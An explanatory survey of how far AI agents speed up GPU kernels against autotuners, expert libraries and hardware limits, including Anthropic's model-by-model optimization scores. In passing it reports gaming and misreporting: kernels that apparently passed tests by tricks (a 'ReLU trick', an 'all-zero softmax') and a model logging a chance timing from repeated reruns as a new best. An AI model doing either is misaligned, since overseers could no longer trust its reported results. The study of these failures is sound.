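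The geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out, is less sensitive to extreme values. For GPT-5.4 with 15 trials, the geometric mean speedup is 2.15 against eager mode and 1.91 against torch.compile. The median best represents a typical task, and by that measure a user of torch.compile could expect a gain of 23 to 43%.

### Models against autotuners

TVM allows a fairly clean comparison between a language model and an older search, because both can choose from the same schedule changes. In *REASONING COMPILER* (2025), GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, proposes the next change based on the last three versions of a program and their predicted speeds. The baseline is MetaSchedule, a TVM tuner with a search method similar to Ansor's.

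The test covered five kernels on each of five processors. On average, the search with the language model made the kernels 5.0 times as fast as untuned code, compared with 2.7 times for MetaSchedule. MetaSchedule also used about 5.8 times as many trials on average, with 160 to 2,760 per kernel compared with 20 to 510 for the search with the language model.

On an Intel Core i9, MetaSchedule and the search with the model reached speedups within 6% of each other for four of the five kernels, so the model mostly saved time there. On other processors, MetaSchedule stopped far short of what its search space offered. In 2,520 trials, it made one convolution on an AMD server chip only 1.3 times as fast as untuned code, while the search with the model made it 4.8 times as fast in 470 trials, using the same search space.

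Tang and colleagues trained a small model to write a complete TVM script in one attempt, without a search. On an NVIDIA H100, its first script typically took about 1/39 of MetaSchedule's tuning time. For an 8-bit matrix multiplication, the model took 1.2 minutes, compared with 50 for MetaSchedule, and its kernel was 1.6 times as fast. For a softmax, it took one minute, compared with 29, and its kernel was 3.2 times as fast. The model's multiplication kernel was 585 times as fast as TVM's untuned default, and MetaSchedule's was 374 times as fast, so a tool can look much more impressive when it is compared only with untuned code.

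These timings exclude training. Tang and colleagues produced the model's training examples by running MetaSchedule on 54,116 different computations. If a search takes about as long for a new kernel as it did for those computations, the model saves time overall only after it has tuned some 55,000 new kernels. A large company might well tune that many, but a single laboratory would not.

*Record-Remix-Replay* (Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues, 2026) combines OpenAI language models with an autotuner. The models rewrite a kernel's source code, and for each rewrite the autotuner tries 30 combinations of compiler passes and launch settings, such as the number of threads. To make each trial faster, the system records the contents of the chip's memory just before the kernel runs in the real program, then replays only that kernel.

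They compared the combination with the autotuner alone and with OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve that uses language models to rewrite code. On 83 kernels from four scientific programs, the combination had a higher median speedup than either, on both AMD and NVIDIA chips. Each method ran for 200 rounds, but the combination timed 30 settings per round, for up to 6,000 versions in total, while the autotuner alone timed 200. This larger search may explain part of its lead over the autotuner. OpenEvolve usually beat the autotuner too, which suggests that rewriting the source code helped on its own.

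They also tried the system on QUDA, a physics library in regular use. The most time-consuming kernel became 1.33 times as fast because the new version loads each input value once and reuses it for several rows of output. Changing launch settings could not have produced that loop structure. Nichols and colleagues report that the whole program's computing time fell by 28.4%, but making one kernel 1.33 times as fast saves at most 25%, even if that kernel takes up all the running time. The larger figure must therefore include some other effect.

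Adding an autotuner does not always help. Agarwal and colleagues tried 12 tile settings for each of nine generated kernels, and total speed rose by only 1.2%. For seven of the nine kernels, the settings in the generated code were already the best of the 12 or within 2% of the best.

### Models against expert code

Language models gain less on code that is already well tuned. In AMD's *AgentKernelArena*, the best agent made 20 kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, 9.04 times as fast on average. The average speedup was 2.75 times for 20 Triton kernels and 1.20 times for four tasks from AMD's own library rocPRIM. Four tasks are too few for a precise figure, and the three groups contain different computations, but this decline would be expected if most of the large gains came from untuned code.

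NVIDIA's libraries are similarly hard to beat. In Agarwal and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for seven of the eight convolutions, and three beat PyTorch, which normally uses NVIDIA's cuDNN for convolutions. Zeng and colleagues' generated attention kernels came close to FlashAttention's speed for some text lengths but were slower for others. For Mamba, a type of language model that does not use attention, their kernels sometimes beat the hand-written ones. This is probably because the generated code also covered the reshaping and projection steps around the central computation, which the expert kernels leave to PyTorch.

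Costa and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra translate Triton kernels into PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, without using Triton's compiler. They compared the results with the same Triton kernels after autotuning. Simple operations such as ReLU ran within about 1% of Triton's speed, because memory bandwidth already limited them. Matrix multiplication with 16-bit numbers matched Triton's speed on two chips but reached only 0.83 times that speed on the H100. Less common kernels gained more. The largest speedup was 3.34 times, for BitDelta, which multiplies by a matrix of one-bit weights. The new code unpacks the bits directly into the form that the tensor cores read, a step that Triton's compiler does not offer.

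On the B200, GPT-6 Astra's best attention kernel from five runs was 1.37 times as fast as Costa and colleagues' Triton kernel, and the average was 1.24 times as fast. The new kernel gives each thread a full row of scores, so threads no longer exchange partial results. It is probably still much slower than FlashAttention-4, which was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as Triton on that chip. If the same ratio applied to Costa and colleagues' kernel, GPT-6 Astra's best version would run at half to two thirds of FlashAttention-4's speed.

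Costa and colleagues also tried to replace tests with proofs. A tool called Volta can prove that two kernels compute the same function for all inputs, ignoring rounding, which would catch both the ReLU trick and the all-zero softmax. Volta did not at first support many features of the newest chips, and when every kernel had to pass it, matrix multiplication on the B200 fell from 1.03 times Triton's speed to 0.24 times, and attention fell from 1.37 to 0.78. After extending Volta, they could verify 10 of the 12 common kernels in their test and 6 of 10 from recent research papers without slowing the kernels down.

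The table sorts the main gains by whether an autotuner could have found them.

| Gain | Baseline | Budget | Speedup over baseline | Within an autotuner's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM schedules, *REASONING COMPILER* | MetaSchedule, 160 to 2,760 trials | 20 to 510 trials | 1.9 on average | Yes, the search space is the same |
| TVM scripts, Tang and colleagues | MetaSchedule | One script | 1.6 and 3.2 in two examples | Yes, though MetaSchedule did not find them |
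| QUDA kernel, Nichols and colleagues | Existing library code | 200 rewrites, 30 settings each | 1.33 | No, the loops have a new structure |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication on the H100, Costa and colleagues | Autotuned Triton | Roughly $5 to $12 | 1.61 | Partly: larger tiles yes, fewer waits between threads no |
| BitDelta, Costa and colleagues | Autotuned Triton | $15 | 3.34 | No, it unpacks the weights in a new way |
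| Attention on the B200, Costa and colleagues | Autotuned Triton | $15 per run | 1.37 at best | No, it divides the work among threads differently |

When the model and the autotuner searched the same space, the model found good versions sooner and sometimes found better ones. The model also made changes that no autotuner could have made, but most were local improvements to a known algorithm, and none was comparable to the invention of FlashAttention.

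Agents can also move a whole program to a type of chip it wasn't written for, which goes far beyond autotuning. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes an example from September 2026 that involved factoring RSA numbers, products of two large primes that serve as a public test of encryption. The record had been an 829-bit number since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. In both cases, agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors. Factoring records depend on available hardware as well as code speed, so these results do not measure any speedup over well-tuned software.

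### How much running time is left to save

By Amdahl's formula, the benefit of a faster kernel to a whole program depends on the kernel's share of the running time. Agarwal and colleagues measured this share for several neural networks. When the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B generates text, about 80% of the time goes to cuBLAS and FlashAttention, and 16.8% goes to operations that a generated kernel has a realistic chance of speeding up. GPT-5.6 beat PyTorch on 39% of single operations, and its median speedup of 1.235 saves 19% of an operation's time. The whole program would save about 0.168 × 0.39 × 0.19 = 1.2%. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the saving would be about 0.7%, because large multiplications take up even more of the time.

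Zeng and colleagues report far larger gains for whole programs. On an A100, their generated kernels made text generation 3.0 times as fast with Qwen3-4B and 1.8 times as fast with Llama-2-13B. Their baseline was eager mode, in which the chip spends time waiting as many small kernels are started one after another. Agarwal and colleagues counted only the time the chip spends computing or moving data, which probably explains much of the difference. Well-tuned serving software already removes most of the waiting, so a company that uses it could expect gains closer to the lower estimate.

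Recommendation systems, which choose products or posts to show a user, offer more room for speedup. Agarwal and colleagues measured one that spent 58.2% of its time on operations that a generated kernel might speed up, mainly looking up entries in large tables. GPT-5.6 beat PyTorch on 5 of 12 such tasks, with a median speedup of 1.55. These gains would cut the system's total running time by about 8.6%. The best kernel, which did eight lookups at once and wrote the results directly into one table, ran 6.9 times as fast as PyTorch.

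## Do gains from language models keep coming?

When a language model searches for faster versions of a single kernel, the gains tend to level off, much as they do with an autotuner. Newer models then find faster versions of the same program, but their largest gains have been on programs that started out slow. Whole systems speed up far less than individual kernels, and few published figures show how much a second round of tuning adds.

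### More attempts on one kernel

Ye and colleagues measured how speed rises with search effort when agents write a kernel from scratch. Their test kernel is part of k-means, a method for sorting data into groups. It compares each of about 2.1 million points with 1,024 group centres to find the nearest. They recorded each run's fastest correct kernel after every 5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), up to 80 million.

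When the agents wrote in CAKE's own language, their average kernel overtook an existing tuned kernel within 55 million tokens and kept improving. By 80 million tokens, all three runs had met the researchers' preset criterion for a plateau. Three other runs, in which the agents wrote low-level code directly, had not levelled off by then. Their average kernel was still slower than the tuned one, though the best of the three was 15% faster than it, so a larger budget might have narrowed the difference.

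The search levelled off well before the hardware limit, so there was probably still speed to gain. Comparing the points with the centres takes about 550 billion operations, which a B200 could do in 0.24 milliseconds at its peak rate. The tuned kernel took 0.94 milliseconds, and the agents' best kernel in the median run took 0.82. The true gap is smaller because this estimate leaves out the work of picking the nearest centre.

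Changing the method can restart progress in a search that has levelled off. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a kernel-writing contest entry whose human developers got past plateaus by switching between GPT and Claude models, changing the kind of code the agents wrote and having agents debate each other. A plateau therefore reflects the limits of a particular combination of model, language and instructions, and doesn't show that the kernel has reached its best possible speed.

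It is also possible to see gains where there are none, because the best result so far can keep improving by chance after real progress has ended. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on tests of the model, describes a case in which the model finished optimizing a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. The typical time was 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a lucky 7.473 as a new best. That is 1.4% faster than the typical time, or about two standard deviations below it. Chance alone would produce about four results that low in 160 runs.

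Noise in the baseline makes this worse. For this reason, *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026), a paper on keeping such searches from stagnating, uses one stored timing of PyTorch's version as the baseline. A gain of 1 or 2% late in a search means little unless someone times the final kernel again.

### Newer models on the same task

Anthropic has given successive Claude models the same two optimization tasks. The first is to speed up a kernel, scored by the best speedup the model achieves. The second is to speed up the training of a small language model, scored by the average speedup over about 30 attempts. In June 2026 Anthropic repeated the training test for ten models on one type of processor, because earlier runs had used several types, which made their scores hard to compare.

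| Model | Average speedup, training task | Best speedup, kernel task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.95 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.34 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.55 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.45 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.75 | 190, or 427 with other software around the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.52 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.81 | 399 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.67 | 372 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.64 | |
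| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.61 | 431 |

On the training task, the speedup rose from about 4x to 70x in a little over a year. But every model starts from the same slow program, so these gains do not accumulate the way yearly compiler gains do. Someone who already had a typical program from Mythos Preview would gain about 14% by replacing it with one from Mythos 5. The two models appeared only about two months apart, so this small gain is weak evidence of a plateau.

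The averages also depend on how long a model keeps optimizing. Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7 on average because it typically judged the result good enough after one round of further improvements and stopped. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7.

On the kernel task, changing the software around the model improved the result about as much as changing the model did. Opus 4.6 reached a speedup of 190 with Anthropic's standard software for giving the model tools and managing its attempts, and 427 with an experimental version. Mythos 5 later reached 431 with the standard version. Perhaps 430 is close to the limit for this task, and Mythos 5 could reach it without the experimental software. Running Mythos 5 with that software would test whether higher speedups are possible.

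People also face diminishing returns on this kernel. Anthropic equates a 4× speedup with one hour of human effort, 200× with eight hours and 300× with 40 hours, so the last 32 hours increase the speedup by only 50%.

Newer models have much less room to outperform older ones when a kernel is already well tuned. In Costa and colleagues' matrix multiplication test, GPT-6 Astra's kernel was only about 15% faster than GPT-5.5's.

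Both of Anthropic's series end with Mythos 5. Anthropic did not run these tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, because the results no longer play a significant part in its risk assessments. The most useful comparison therefore omits the strongest current models.

### How far kernels are from the hardware limit

NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* contains 235 problems taken from 124 AI models and scores kernels on a B200 by how much of their excess time they remove. Excess time is any time beyond the hardware limit. If T_b is the baseline's time, T_k the new kernel's time and T_lim the limit, then

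score = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_lim) / (T_b − T_lim)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose the baseline is PyTorch's version, which takes 100 microseconds, and the limit is 20 microseconds. A new kernel that takes 49 microseconds is 29 above the limit, while the baseline is 80 above it, so the new kernel scores 80 / (80 + 29) = 0.73. It is about twice as fast as PyTorch's version but could still become almost 2.5 times faster.

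NVIDIA's own agents had a median score of 0.732 against PyTorch. The formula turns each score into a share of excess time removed.

| Kind of kernel | Problems | Median score | Excess time removed | Typical speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.688 | 55% | 2.0 |
| Sequences of operations | 82 | 0.761 | 69% | 2.7 |
| Low-precision kernels (8-bit and 4-bit numbers) | 33 | 0.757 | 68% | 2.9 |
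| Kernels for running three well-known model families | 26 | 0.789 | 73% | 3.4 |
| All | 235 | 0.732 | 63% | |

All four groups still have room for improvement. NVIDIA's agents typically left 45% of the excess time in single operations, the most of any group, and 27% in the kernels for well-known model families, the least. These agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so agents that write their own low-level code should get closer to the limit.

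However, the limit itself is uncertain. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR*, found that taking cache sizes into account roughly doubled the shortest possible time for KernelBench's tasks. Assuming that operations are fused lowers the limit, which for complete neural networks leaves 7.8 times as much room for improvement as treating each operation separately. A different algorithm can lower the limit further. For example, changing the order of the matrix products in one of DeepSeek's attention methods halved the arithmetic.

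Across the workloads in *SOL-ExecBench*, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation (0.10) with the remaining distance to the limit. Kernels three times as fast as PyTorch's had closed anywhere from less than 20% to more than 80% of the gap, depending on how slow PyTorch's version was.

### What reaches production

According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve made an important matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster by finding better ways to divide the multiplication into smaller ones. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. By Amdahl's formula, making a kernel s times as fast saves p × (1 − 1/s) of the total running time, where p is the kernel's original share of that time. The kernel therefore took up roughly 5% of the training time.

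If "23% faster" means s = 1.23, the kernel's own time fell by 18.7%, so p = 0.01 / 0.187 = 5.3%. But in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve the Google AI that writes its own code*, DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov describes a 23% improvement in running time. If that means the kernel's time fell by 23%, p = 0.01 / 0.23 = 4.3%. Google presumably rounded the 1%, so the true share p could be from about 2% to 8%.

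The kernel accounts for 5.3% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could save no more than that. A second 23% speedup of the kernel would save another 0.8% of the original training time, and the tenth such speedup would save less than 0.2%. If AlphaEvolve instead sped up every part of the program by 23%, training time would fall by almost 19%. So Google would do better to move on to other code than to keep improving this kernel.

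Meta reports that KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and hardware platform it tried, with speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads. Development time fell from weeks to hours. KernelEvolve may continue to save labour even if speedups shrink, because engineers need working kernels for every new chip. But the range of speedups gives little idea of how much running time is saved across Meta's systems, because that also depends on each kernel's share of the total.

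In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a kernel's gain remains when the kernel runs in a complete model. They gave five agents the kernels used in 11 AI models and compared the results with the expert-written kernels in production software. Three of the agents spent a median of 6 to 12 hours on each kernel. Four of the five achieved average speedups between 1.6x and 6.6x, depending on the agent and the size of the task.

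In the complete models, the average speedup was between 0.96 and 1.25 times. Gains were larger where the new kernels took up most of the running time, as in the image-recognition model YOLOv10, which ran 2.2 times as fast. Language models ran within 6% of their previous speed. The production software's own speed changed by 1 to 9% for the median model over four months, so a lead of a few percent may not last.

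Many kernels also failed outside the test. Only 22 of 110 sets of winning kernels ran correctly without changes. The others often conflicted with PyTorch's compiler or failed on data sizes that the test had not included. The agent KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code but adds steps for planning and review. After Oliaro and colleagues removed the faulty kernels, KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's in 6, even though Claude Code's were at least as fast in isolation. More reliable kernels may therefore bring some of the next gains in production.

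### Second rounds

Oliaro and colleagues also tried a second round, in which agents optimized larger parts of each model again, building on the small kernels they had already finished. For the largest parts, the number of kernels that were both correct and faster rose from 45 to 80 across all agents. On complete models, one agent's average speedup rose from 1.15 to 1.25 and another's from 0.96 to 1.10, but KDA's fell from 1.13 to about 1.05.

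Ye and colleagues provide an example on a new chip, Blackwell. Alpha-MoE is a kernel for mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only a few of their parts. Its developers wrote it for the earlier Hopper chip, and CAKE's agents rewrote it for Blackwell. The new version was 17 to 22% faster than an existing library's version in GPU time alone. It was 4.0 to 6.2 times as fast when the pauses between steps were included, partly because it starts two operations and the library starts five. People wrote the Hopper version, so the example shows that agents can find gains on a new chip but not whether their second gain is smaller than their first.

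Google's published gains from AlphaEvolve now extend to new problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. AlphaEvolve also cut unnecessary disk writes in Google's Spanner database by 20%, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its models. Google gives no second figure for the Gemini kernel. These examples show that AlphaEvolve still finds slow code to improve, but each is a first gain on a new problem.

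### Improving the compiler itself

A small gain in a compiler can be worth more than a large one in a kernel. If a compiler made every program 1% faster, Gemini's training would speed up about as much as it did from the faster matrix multiplication, and all other programs would speed up too. Google reports one compiler result, in which AlphaEvolve suggested new optimizations that reduced the storage space of software by nearly 9%. Google does not give a figure for speed.

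Every change CAKE's agents make to their compiler has to pass tests on the earlier kernels. There are now more than 400 compilation tests and 399 tests of correct output. An improvement made for one kernel is then available to all later ones.

*CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a separate system for Ascend AI chips despite the similar name, adds notes to a library after each run. They record compiler errors with their fixes, the code changes that removed bottlenecks, and corrections from people. Another agent uses these notes to propose improvements to the system, and people then review the proposals.

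If such improvements build on each other, gains could last longer than those from any search on a single kernel. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same new kernel with an early and a late version of the compiler. Ye and colleagues' main experiment compared CAKE's language with direct low-level code, which shows that the language helps but not that it keeps getting better. The benefits are also limited to kernels that agents write in CAKE's language, whereas an improvement to GCC or LLVM would reach ordinary software.

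### Old kernels and new ones

Ye and colleagues' agents produced kernels that matched or beat ten of eleven expert-tuned ones, but by no more than about 27%. On Kimi Delta Attention, a newer attention method, their kernel was 2.05 times as fast as the official one. Many kernels still seem to be poorly tuned, and agents can speed each of them up substantially once. After that, gains depend on how quickly new operations, number formats and chips arrive.

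This makes a plateau most likely in running established language models, where a few heavily tuned kernels take up most of the time. For example, Ye and colleagues' agents cut the running time of one small matrix multiplication kernel by 18 to 23%. A language model that used the faster kernel produced up to 7.6% more text per second on one GPU, but on four GPUs the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

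Gains are more likely to continue for newer and less common software. Most kernels in *SOL-ExecBench* still have runtimes well above their lower limit, and AI developers keep inventing operations that nobody has tuned. Stronger models may also find better algorithms, which would reduce that limit. Anthropic's training task shows that a year of progress in models can bring much larger gains when the starting program is slow.

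Neither case has the long-term data it needs. A good test would use a fixed set of kernels with known hardware limits, start each new model from the best kernels its predecessor found, and give every model the same budget. Any speedup from one model to the next would then be new progress, whereas current tests mostly measure how quickly each model can reproduce earlier gains.
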